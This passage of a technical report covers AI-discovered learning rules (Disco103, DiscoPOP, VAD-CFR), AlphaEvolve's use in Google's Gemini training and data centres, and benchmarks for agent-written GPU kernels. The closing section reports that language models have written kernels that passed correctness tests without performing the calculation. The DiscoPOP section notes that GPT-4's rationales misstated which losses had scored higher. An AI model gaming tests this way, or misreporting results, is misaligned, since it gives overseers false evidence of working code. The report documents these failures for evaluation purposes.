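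Luo also transplanted memories from agents whose rewards had been a thousand times the normal size into agents whose rewards were one-thousandth the normal size. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, the recipients scored 0.02 if the transplanted memory stayed fixed and 0.53 if it could keep changing. Agents that started with an empty memory scored 0.68. An agent's history can thus make Disco103 less effective, although the rule partly recovers if it can overwrite the stored memory.

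These experiments show what the memory does in one small game. In a simplified version of Breakout, resetting it did not narrow the range of usable rewards. Someone who wants to rely on Disco103 for a new task would have to repeat this kind of test on that task, because inspecting the weights does not reveal what the memory does.

### Tests by other researchers

Oh and colleagues released the discovery and evaluation code and the Disco103 weights under an open-source licence. By the end of 2026, at least three studies had built on this work. None repeated the discovery process at its original scale or the full Atari evaluation, so they neither confirm nor contradict the score of 13.86.

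Gaspard's rerun is the closest to a replication. It started from a random meta-network and replaced the video games with 16 artificial ones, whose rules and rewards came from randomly generated neural networks. Discovery used about 225 million steps, less than a hundredth of Disco57's total. The resulting rule trained better agents than the random meta-network on all 26 test games, including ten not used in discovery. This supports the basic claim that the procedure can turn a useless rule into a useful one.

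Gaspard also compared the rules with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015 that learns the value of each action. The table shows average scores after four million steps, with five agents per game. Higher scores are better.

| Game | Random meta-network | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
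| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The old algorithm beat Disco103 on four of the six games, and on Breakout Disco103 did barely better than a random meta-network. The conditions differed greatly from those of the original evaluation, which gave agents 200 million steps and a large network that processed game images. Gaspard's agents were small networks that received the 128 bytes of the game console's memory or, in the first two games, a few measurements. The results are therefore weak evidence about Disco103 at full scale, but they suggest that a well-known algorithm may still be the better choice for someone with a small problem and a modest budget.

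Luo also tried Disco103 on the full Atari version of Pong, but the agent didn't learn to play in any of the 30 runs. The runs had only about a million steps, and the first layer of the agent's network had stopped responding to the screen, so the failure may be due to the set-up rather than the rule.

Luo also tested how well agents adapted when the controls were reversed after they had learned Catch. Agents trained with DQN did slightly better than those trained with Disco103 when DQN's store of past steps was reduced to match Disco103's. Disco103 had seemed much better when DQN could store up to 100,000 steps, but DQN was then still learning from many steps taken before the change.

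Disco103 was learned from agents that acted alone. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) studied it with a partner that was learning at the same time. In a navigation task, a team with a Disco103 agent improved by 1.07 points in short training runs. But when they paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the pair scored 0.12 points less than before training. The team's gain had come from the partner's learning or from habits specific to that pair.

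The results were better in Overcooked, a game where two agents share a cramped kitchen. Agents trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, scored 18.5 with their usual partner but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and collided with them less than half as often. This suggests that the rule can be useful in settings unlike those where it was discovered. The results also show that a team's score alone is poor evidence of what an agent has learned.

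### What people still fixed

DiscoRL automates the step that turns an agent's experience into targets, but people designed most of the rest. They chose the agent's architecture, including the value q and the auxiliary policy prediction, and how an agent moves towards its targets. They also chose the meta-objective, maximizing the reward that agents collect, and the procedure for optimizing it. The rewards came from the games' designers.

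The choice of environments is a design decision too, because it determines which learning problems the rule becomes good at. In 2020, Oh and colleagues suggested that success in this field could shift researchers' work from inventing algorithms to building suitable sets of environments. Some of that work can be automated. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) describes a follow-up to LPG. Gaspard explains that this method adapts the training grid worlds according to how far the learned rule lags behind a reference algorithm. People still defined the family of grid worlds it could choose from.

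### Language models

The three follow-up studies cover games and simulated robots. Neither they nor DeepMind's page on DiscoRL reports using the rule to train a language model. Luo notes that language models that improve through reinforcement learning use objectives such as PPO and GRPO, both designed by people.

One likely obstacle to training language models with DiscoRL is that the agent must output a separate set of predictions z for every possible action. That is manageable in an Atari game, which has at most 18 actions, but a language model chooses each word fragment from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. A language model also often gets a single score for a whole answer, while most of the games give points along the way. Researchers would probably have to redesign the agent's outputs and repeat the discovery process on language tasks before DiscoRL could compete with PPO on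 them.

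## DiscoPOP and VAD-CFR: learning rules proposed as readable code

Unlike DiscoRL, some outer loops have a language model write the learning rule as code, as Eureka does with rewards. Two rules written this way are DiscoPOP, a loss for training language models on human preferences, and VAD-CFR, a procedure for learning to play games such as poker.

### Training on preferences

After learning from large amounts of text, a chat model usually trains on *preferences*. Each example has a prompt, two answers, and a rater's choice between them. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model on these choices and then uses it for reinforcement learning. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, skips both steps and trains the language model on the pairs with an ordinary loss.

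For each pair, the loss depends on one number:

ρ = log( π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

Here π is the probability the model gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability it gave before preference training. ρ starts at 0. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, ρ rises to log 4, or about 1.39.

DPO minimizes log(1 + exp(−β·ρ)), where β is a constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. This loss always falls as ρ rises, so every pair pushes the model towards the preferred answer. The formula comes from a statistical model of how people choose. Other functions of ρ can also work, and people had already proposed several, so the choice of function was a natural target for a search.

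### How the search worked

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) started by showing GPT-4 four human-designed losses with their scores. GPT-4 returned a short rationale, a name and the code for a new loss. If the code failed a basic test, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. If the code passed, the evaluator used the new loss to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which took about 30 minutes on eight A100 chips.

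Each loss's fitness was the MT-Bench score of the model trained with it. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversational questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. Each score went into the prompt before GPT-4 wrote the next loss. The search evaluated about 100 losses.

The differences in fitness were small. DPO scored 7.888, DiscoPOP 7.916 and the highest-scoring discovery, DBAQL, 7.978. An officially released model trained with DPO on the same recipe scored 7.810, so two models trained with the same loss differed by more than DiscoPOP's gain over DPO. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP for its unusual shape and its results on further tests, so those tests were not fully independent checks of that choice.

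GPT-4's rationales are not a reliable guide to the search. After one loss scored 7.709, GPT-4 wrote that this loss had outperformed two earlier ones, which had higher scores of 7.881 and 7.84.

### The DiscoPOP formula

DiscoPOP blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential loss:

(1 − s)·log(1 + exp(−β·ρ)) + s·exp(−β·ρ), with s = 1/(1 + exp(−β·ρ/0.05))

The blending weight s rises from 0 to 1 as ρ rises. The search always used β = 0.05, and at that value s depends only on ρ. The table compares the two losses at this setting.

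| ρ | Weight s on the exponential loss | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −2.37 | 0.09 | 0.754 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.658 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.474 | 0.607 |

DPO's loss falls all the way down the column. DiscoPOP's falls to a dip at −2.37, rises to a hump at 1.44, then falls again. It rises because the exponential loss is higher than the logistic loss near zero (1 versus 0.69), so shifting weight to the exponential loss raises the total.

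A function is *convex* if a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. DiscoPOP's loss is not convex, because the line from the dip to the point at ρ = 10 has a height of about 0.73 at ρ = 1.44, where the loss is 0.878. Gradient descent on DiscoPOP can get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point overall, which can't happen with a convex function.

Training starts at ρ = 0, where DiscoPOP's loss rises with ρ, so the first steps of gradient descent push the model towards the rejected answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the non-convex stretch might help by acting as a curriculum or by adding randomness. They found that the model trained with DiscoPOP was the worst of four at ranking held-out pairs correctly, even though it did well on MT-Bench.

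### Results on other tasks

Lu and colleagues tested the discovered losses on AlpacaEval, a set of single questions, and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 models again judged the outputs. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model's output, with standard errors of about 1 to 1.4 points. PADLL and CELL are two other losses that GPT-4 wrote during the search.

| Loss | Answers, against GPT-4 | Answers, against the starting model | Summaries, against the ones people preferred |
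|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.2% | 78.7% | 88.3% |
| DiscoPOP | 13.2% | 79.3% | 87.6% |
| PADLL | 14.1% | 81.1% | 88.5% |
| CELL | 10.3% | 71.8% | 86.3% |
| DBAQL | 10.7% | 72.1% | 84.7% |

DiscoPOP's lead over DPO on answers is too small to be conclusive, and on summaries the two are about equal. Its lead was clearest after adjusting for answer length, when it beat the starting model 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 63.3 percent for DPO. DBAQL had the best MT-Bench score in the search but did worse than DPO on all three measures in the table, so a high MT-Bench score was a poor guide to performance on other tasks. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DiscoPOP was optimized directly on the final task. The paper's own search used simulated control tasks, and the losses it found were then transferred to language models.

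Results for the other two losses hint at why DiscoPOP works. CELL combines the same two components in fixed equal parts and did clearly worse on answers, so the changing mix seems to matter. But PADLL did about as well as DiscoPOP with a much simpler rule, which takes DPO's loss and halves its weight when ρ is negative. PADLL always pushes towards the preferred answer, so a good loss doesn't need DiscoPOP's hump. PADLL did fall behind on summaries after adjusting for length, winning 76.1 percent of the time compared with 81.9 percent for DiscoPOP.

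### Where DiscoPOP breaks down

GPT-4's original code computed the blending weight from ρ instead of βρ. The search could not expose this error because β never changed. Lu and colleagues found similar errors in five of the seven losses they catalogued and rewrote the formulas.

They then trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using nine values of β. DiscoPOP generally did better than DPO at moderate values, but with β at 0.01 the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. Lu and colleagues suspect it was caught in the dip. The formula fits that explanation, since lowering β from 0.05 to 0.01 moves the hump from ρ = 1.44 to 7.2, five times as far from the start. With β at 2.5 or more, the loss spiked and training collapsed, possibly because the slopes around the hump were too steep.

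Lu and colleagues also suggested that the dip might help by trapping pairs with noisy or incorrect labels. In the film-review data, 1.35 percent of training pairs lay between the dip and the hump. The two reviews in each of these pairs differed in positivity by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.86 for all pairs, so their labels were probably harder to get right.

This is weak evidence. Pairs below the dip seem to have been almost as hard, with an average difference of 1.14. (The paper gives that figure for the pairs above the hump, but its averages only add up if the two rows are swapped.) Difficult pairs may end up with a low ρ under any loss, and the analysis doesn't compare the results with DPO. It also gives the positions of the dip and hump as values of β·ρ, but they fit the formula only as values of ρ, so the 1.35 percent may be the wrong pairs.

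### Regret minimization

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a good strategy has to mix actions unpredictably. The usual goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Distance from that goal is measured by *exploitability*, the average amount each player could gain by switching to the best possible reply, which is zero at an equilibrium.

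*Counterfactual regret minimization*, or CFR, approaches an equilibrium through repeated self-play. At every decision point, it tracks each action's *regret*, a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then plays actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If betting has a regret of 3, checking 1 and folding −2, the next strategy bets 75 percent of the time, checks 25 percent and never folds. CFR outputs the average of its strategies over all iterations, because any single strategy may be far from equilibrium.

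People have improved CFR by changing these steps. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, Discounted CFR shrinks old regrets, and predictive versions count the latest regret a second time as a forecast of the next one.

### What VAD-CFR changes

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system, to search for further changes. The search started from CFR+ and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model. AlphaEvolve could edit the code that adds up regrets, the code that turns them into a strategy and the code that averages the strategies. The evaluator scored each program by its exploitability after 1,000 iterations, averaged over four small games, with lower exploitability counting as better. It could calculate this exactly, so lucky training runs could not distort the selection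 as they can in Eureka.

The resulting algorithm, Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR (VAD-CFR), changes all three pieces:

- **Adding up regrets.** At iteration t, VAD-CFR multiplies an old regret by tᵃ/(tᵃ + 1), where a is normally 1.5 for positive regrets and −0.1 for negative ones. At iteration 100, a positive regret keeps 99.9 percent of its value and a negative one only 39 percent, so an action that did badly early on soon gets another chance. When recent regrets are large, which the code treats as volatility, both exponents fall by up to 0.5. The negative regret then keeps only 6 percent. VAD-CFR also increases new positive regrets by 10 percent.
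- **Choosing a strategy.** It adds the latest regret again, with a weight that shrinks over time, and raises the positive totals to the power 1.5. Regrets of 3 and 1 then give probabilities of 84 and 16 percent instead of 75 and 25.
- **Averaging.** It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average. After that, later iterations count more, with further adjustments for the size of the regrets.

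Li and colleagues compared VAD-CFR with seven hand-designed versions of CFR on 18 games, including poker variants, Liar's Dice and Battleship. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 games and was among the best three on all 18. They report the margins as curves on a logarithmic scale instead of in a table, so it is easier to see how often VAD-CFR won than by how much.

The 18 games include the four from the search, and most of the others are variants of those games with more players, cards or sides on a die. Only three, Colonel Blotto and two versions of Battleship, come from different families. The largest game has 347,810 decision points, far fewer than full-scale poker. The algorithm also comes from a single AlphaEvolve run, so nobody knows how often the search would find something as good.

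### Readable but unexplained

A reader can check every line of DiscoPOP and VAD-CFR without learning why they work or where they will fail. VAD-CFR's code has helpful comments, but some are misleading. One describes the strategy step as a projection of the regrets after the current update, but the regrets the code receives already include that update. The step therefore counts the latest regret twice, as the predictive methods do.

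The averaging code is less clear. One factor reduces the weight of iterations with large regrets, while another increases it. The code also includes a line to keep the second factor from falling below 0.1, which has no effect because the factor is always at least 1. A reader can find this useless line from the code alone, but can't tell whether the two opposing factors help.

Li and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time and measured the effect on games not used in the search. The volatility tracking that gives VAD-CFR its name made little difference, although the abstract lists it first among the reasons the algorithm succeeds. They then wrote a shorter version, WOP-CFR, which has fixed exponents and no volatility tracking or 10 percent boost. It keeps the uneven treatment of positive and negative regrets, the modified strategy step and the 500-iteration delay. WOP-CFR did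 better overall than VAD-CFR on the held-out games. It had the lowest exploitability on 14 of the 18 games when compared with the hand-designed baselines.

The 500-iteration delay may be fitted to the test, because it is exactly half of the 1,000 iterations used to compute fitness. Someone who stopped the algorithm after 400 iterations would have no learned average strategy.

The same work also produced an algorithm for *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a method that builds a population of strategies. In each round, PSRO chooses a mixture of the existing strategies, finds the best reply to that mixture and adds it to the population. AlphaEvolve rewrote the code that chooses the mixture. The result, SHOR-PSRO, combines a form of regret matching with a bias towards the best single strategies. This bias weakens over time.

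Removing the regret matching ruined SHOR-PSRO's performance, but removing the pull, or keeping its strength fixed, slightly improved results on held-out games. So Li and colleagues wrote a simpler version, PM-PSRO, which also did better than the original on those games. Both versions outperformed the established methods on thousands of randomly generated games. These results are better evidence of generality than those from the card and dice games, because the random games had no connection to the search.

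These experiments identify useful parts, but they don't prove that the algorithms will reach an equilibrium. Li and colleagues give no such guarantee for either simplified version, and many human-designed methods also lack one. In *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) note that even a leading predictive version of CFR in which the players update in turn has no general guarantee. They show that halving the prediction in its underlying regret-matching rule guarantees convergence in two-player zero-sum games, and the modified solver was competitive with the best existing ones on 15 benchmarks. Their proof does not cover VAD-CFR, which lowers its prediction weight over time and changes several other steps.

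Theory has also explained only part of DiscoPOP. *DPO Unchained* (2025) derives a broad family of preference losses from theories of human choice. These losses can be non-convex, but they must move in one direction as ρ rises, which DiscoPOP's loss does not. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites the losses Lu and colleagues found as evidence that non-convex losses can work, but derives its own loss from mathematical conditions rather than from DiscoPOP's formula.

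## AlphaEvolve: evolved code in the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, the system that produced VAD-CFR, has also written code that Google runs in production. One of its programs speeds up a kernel used to train Gemini, Google's family of large language models, and Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind white paper, describes the method and its first deployments. Google measured the production figures on its own systems, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements.

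### How AlphaEvolve searches

A user starts with a program and adds comments to mark the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the program stays fixed, including the evaluator, which can return several scores. The starting version must run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.

In each iteration, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few other programs as inspiration, and builds a prompt from their code, their scores and instructions for proposing changes. Users can add background material such as equations or research papers. The language model can also suggest better instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database.

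The model outputs search-and-replace edits, each containing an exact passage of the current code and its replacement. In an example from the white paper, the model edits a program that trains an image classifier. It increases the number of network blocks from three to six and replaces Adam with AdamW, with a short explanation. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

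AlphaEvolve evaluates programs in stages, much as Lion was selected on progressively larger tasks. A small test first removes faulty programs, and only candidates that do well at one stage go on to the next. A full evaluation can use about 100 hours of computing time, spread over many machines. This is practical because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. AlphaEvolve can also evolve hundreds of lines across a whole file, while FunSearch evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines.

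AlphaEvolve's database is designed to keep a variety of programs, because a search that always edited the highest-scoring one would soon fill the database with near-copies of it. The design borrows from two established methods. *MAP-Elites* groups programs by features other than their score and keeps the best in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A 20-line program can then stay in the database alongside a higher-scoring 200-line one, and a later edit may make it the best program. *Island models* split the population into groups that evolve mostly separately and occasionally exchange programs, so that copies of one early success cannot quickly fill the whole population. Novikov and colleagues don't explain how they combined the two methods.

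The AlphaEvolve paper uses two mathematical problems to test whether the evolutionary part is necessary. Repeatedly asking the models to improve the same starting program did clearly worse than having them build on earlier results. Leaving out the background material also hurt performance on both problems. Using only a small model, or letting AlphaEvolve edit only the loss function instead of the whole file, hurt performance on one of them. Each result is an average over three runs.

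### An evolved training procedure

One of the two problems was to multiply small matrices using as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. For two 4×4 matrices, the schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied recursively, uses 49.

Every algorithm of this type corresponds to a set of numbers, which gradient descent can search for. The loss measures how far the numbers are from describing a correct multiplication. AlphaEvolve edited the code for this training process, and one evolved program found an algorithm with 48 multiplications that works for matrices of complex numbers.

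The white paper shows one evolved version of the training code, the result of 15 successive edits. The new code replaces Adam with AdamW and adds random noise to the numbers during training. It also adds a penalty that pulls them towards whole and half values, because the final algorithm has to be exact. The evolved code has 13 adjustable settings, up from two in the starting code.

As with VAD-CFR, the comments in the evolved code are not always accurate. The code randomly replaces some of the numbers, and a comment describes this as a "hallucination loss" that encourages exploration. But the code calculates the main error before it replaces any numbers, so the replacements affect only the added penalties. This matters little because the evaluator rounds the final numbers and checks that they describe an exact multiplication algorithm.

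### Tiling a matrix multiplication

The speed-up in Gemini's training came from a different project, which changed how a kernel divides up the work but not the multiplication algorithm.

A chip does its arithmetic on numbers held in a small, fast memory, while the full matrices sit in a larger, slower one. Moving numbers between the two can take longer than multiplying them. Kernels therefore cut the matrices into rectangular *tiles* and work on a few tiles at a time.

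Suppose A and B are 4×4 matrices and the kernel computes C = AB with 2×2 tiles. To compute the top-left tile of C, it loads the top-left tiles of A and B and multiplies them. It then loads the top-right tile of A and the bottom-left tile of B, multiplies those, and adds the two products. These steps load 16 numbers, so computing all four tiles of C loads 64. The table compares three tile sizes.

| Tile size | Numbers loaded from slow memory | Numbers held in fast memory at once |
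|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 128 | 3 |
| 2×2 | 64 | 12 |
| 4×4 | 32 | 48 |

All three do the same 64 multiplications and produce the same matrix C. Larger tiles need fewer loads because the chip uses each loaded number more often, but they take up more of the fast memory. If the fast memory held 20 numbers, 2×2 would be the best of the three.

The best tile size also depends on the shape of the matrices. With 5×5 matrices, 2×2 tiles would have to cover six rows and six columns, so the chip would spend some time processing padding. On a real chip, it also depends on which block sizes suit the multiplication hardware, how much memory neighbouring operations need and how the compiler behaves.

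Engineers could choose tile sizes by running an automatic search for every matrix shape, but this interrupted researchers whenever a shape changed. They could instead write a *heuristic*, a function that takes the shape of the matrices and returns the tile sizes, but this required detailed knowledge of the kernel and the chip. Google used AlphaEvolve to evolve such a heuristic for an important matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini's training.

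### How Google tested the heuristic

The fitness of each heuristic was the kernel's running time on real TPUs. The team collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, used half in the search and kept the other half to test the result. A heuristic that fitted only the first half would have done worse on the second.

The heuristic chooses only the tile sizes, so a bad heuristic could slow the kernel but not change its results, apart from small rounding differences.

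Novikov and colleagues report that the evolved heuristic made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the experts' heuristic did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Google has put the evolved heuristic into production. The white paper doesn't include the heuristic or give separate results for the held-out shapes.

Google's estimates of the engineering time saved differ. The white paper reports a reduction from several months of dedicated work to days of automated experiments, while the company's announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports a reduction from weeks to days.

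Novikov and colleagues also don't say who authorized the heuristic for production. They name Yanislav Donchev as the leader of the kernel project and thank five people for reviewing the work, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, but they don't say what the reviewers examined.

### What the speed-up is worth

The two figures together give a rough estimate of how much of Gemini's training time these kernels took. Let that share be p. When the kernels run 1.23 times as fast, their share of the original training time falls to p/1.23. The saving is the difference, which Google puts at 1 percent:

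p·(1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so p ≈ 0.053

The kernels therefore took about 5 percent of training time. Running them twice as fast would save about 2.7 percent of the total, and making them infinitely fast would save only about 5 percent. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies whenever one part of a larger process is sped up.

The estimate is sensitive to rounding. If the true saving was between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, the kernels' share was between about 3 and 8 percent. The 23 percent may also be a simple average over shapes, some of which come up more often than others. Matrix multiplication usually takes up far more than 5 percent of a large model's training, so the heuristic presumably covers only some of Gemini's multiplications.

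A saving of 1 percent shortens a 100-day training run by a day, which is still valuable at Google's scale. Novikov and colleagues describe the deployment as a case of Gemini optimizing its own training, but it is a small step towards AI that speeds up its own development. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1 percent. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each round of feedback, from a discovery to an improved AlphaEvolve, takes months.

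### The scheduler, the chip circuit and the attention kernel

An early version of AlphaEvolve improved Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have room, or the other way round, and the leftover capacity is then stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula that scores every machine able to run a waiting job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

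Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. Borg therefore ranks the first machine higher, because the job would use equal shares of its free processors and memory. On the second machine, the job would leave 36 gigabytes of memory free but only 2 processors to use it.

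During the search, a simulator tested candidate formulas on past workloads. The team then tried the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured its effect again after deployment. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so it can't send a job to a machine that can't run it. According to Novikov and colleagues, it recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources on average. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. The team preferred it to a system trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behavior.

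AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. TPU designers verified that the circuit still worked, and Google added the change to an upcoming chip. But the chip would probably have benefited anyway, because the software that turns such designs into physical circuits independently found the same improvement.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate different parts of a text. The white paper reports a speed-up of 32 percent, and Google DeepMind's announcement reports "up to" 32.5 percent. The kernel was for a model already in use on GPUs, not for training Gemini. AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code, which engineers rarely change by hand. Unlike changes to the tiling heuristic, these edits could have produced wrong results. The evaluator therefore compared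 every candidate's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

### Google's claims in 2026

A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind's company post *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In it, Dean mentions a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chips. He doesn't say how much the circuit saves or whether it is the one from 2025. The post also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a store of recently used data), work that had previously taken people months.

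Two of the post's customer examples concern training. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reportedly doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, reports a roughly fourfold speed-up in training and running networks that predict the forces between atoms. The post doesn't describe the starting code or how the companies measured the gains.

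The Klarna case must be very different from Gemini's, because to double the speed of a whole training run, AlphaEvolve had to improve parts that took at least half the time. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Google's. The model's quality also improved, which suggests that some edits changed how the model learns, unless Klarna used the saved time for more training.

The post also credits AlphaEvolve with helping to develop "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models", but doesn't say what they are or whether any model uses them. The acknowledgements include Arthur Conmy, János Kramár and Rohin Shah, who work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, so their teams may have been involved.

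AlphaEvolve is now also a commercial product. Google opened a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and made the system available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, so any company with a Google Cloud account can try to evolve its own training code. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists training large AI models among the system's intended uses.

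Customers still have to define what counts as better, which can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical research, found that experts spent many months refining their goals and often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing what the search produced.

### What successful edits consist of

Outside researchers cannot rerun Google's deployments, but they can study similar open systems. One, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, so the general method does not depend on Google's private code.

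*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four open systems on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. Each run lasted 100 iterations. A language model sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine overlapping types, such as changing constants, fixing bugs or replacing a core part of the algorithm. Its labels exactly matched a human's for about three quarters of a sample of 200 edits.

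The most common type was tuning, which changes constants but not the algorithm. Replacing a core part of the algorithm was rarer but more likely to help, with odds of raising the score about 1.55 times as high. For edits that made the same calculation more efficient, the odds were 1.61 times as high. Edits that added or removed an outside software library had the highest odds ratio, 3.58, but this is the least reliable of the three because it is based on only 104 edits, and this was the one type for which the model's labels did not match the human's well.

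Some gains came from repairing code. One edit moved a definition earlier in a program without changing the algorithm, and the score rose by 9,248 points, presumably because the old version had failed to compile.

To test how much tuning alone could achieve, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical problems and adjusted only their constants. They used Bayesian optimization, a standard method that chooses the next setting to try based on the results so far. With 24 evaluations, tuning matched or beat the final result of the evolutionary run for 13 of the 15 programs they compared. In one case, evolution scored 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

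In the search for Lion, by contrast, changing only the constants did clearly worse than changing the program. But that comparison started from AdamW, while these programs had already gone through many rounds of evolution. Language models may be most useful for finding a new structure early on, after which a conventional tuning method can improve the constants using fewer resources.

Much of the editing in these runs was also wasted. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. The winning program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the other edits did not contribute to it.

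Repeating a successful step rarely gave the same program. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had led to a new best score and used each ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, and typically reached about three quarters of the original score. A reviewer who reads a winning program therefore sees only one of many that the same prompt could have produced.

These findings may not fully apply to AlphaEvolve, which was not among the four systems. Google's published examples contain both kinds of change. The scheduling formula has no finely tuned constants, while the evolved matrix-multiplication code combines new components with 11 additional settings. Nobody outside Google can tell how much of the Gemini heuristic's 23 percent gain came from a new rule and how much from better numbers in an old one.

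The contest problems show why held-out tests matter. The evolutionary systems had access to their scores on public tests, while a separate private set measured how well the programs worked. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 percent of the problems they attempted. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

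## GPU kernels written by agents: claimed and verified speed-ups

Unlike AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic, most machine-written kernels replace the calculation itself, so they can produce wrong answers. Comparing their output with the old code's should catch these errors, but language models have written kernels that passed the tests without doing the calculation. Some reported speed-ups also came mainly from comparison with a slow baseline.

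### How a kernel is judged

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete networks. A language model receives the PyTorch code and must write a faster replacement, usually with kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its graphics chips (GPUs).

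The evaluator runs the PyTorch version and the new kernel on five random inputs and compares their outputs. It also times both over repeated runs. The speed-up is PyTorch's time divided by the new kernel's, so a kernel that takes half as long scores 2.

Two correct kernels rarely give exactly the same output, because computers round. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot hold 100,000,001. In a different order, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Fast kernels often add numbers in a different order from PyTorch, so the evaluator has to allow small differences. A common rule accepts an output y when the reference output is x if

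|y − x| ≤ τ + τ·|x|

With a tolerance τ of 0.001 and a reference output of 2, anything from 1.997 to 2.003 passes.

Researchers disagree about the right tolerance. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes tightening it from 0.01 to 0.0001 to reflect the demands of production. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose 0.001 because they estimate that a correct kernel with several long sums can be off by about 0.0006. They also found that a stricter tolerance can make a model look better. At 0.0001, the average speed-up of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Level 1 rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because the test now rejected many slow kernels that add up long lists of numbers.

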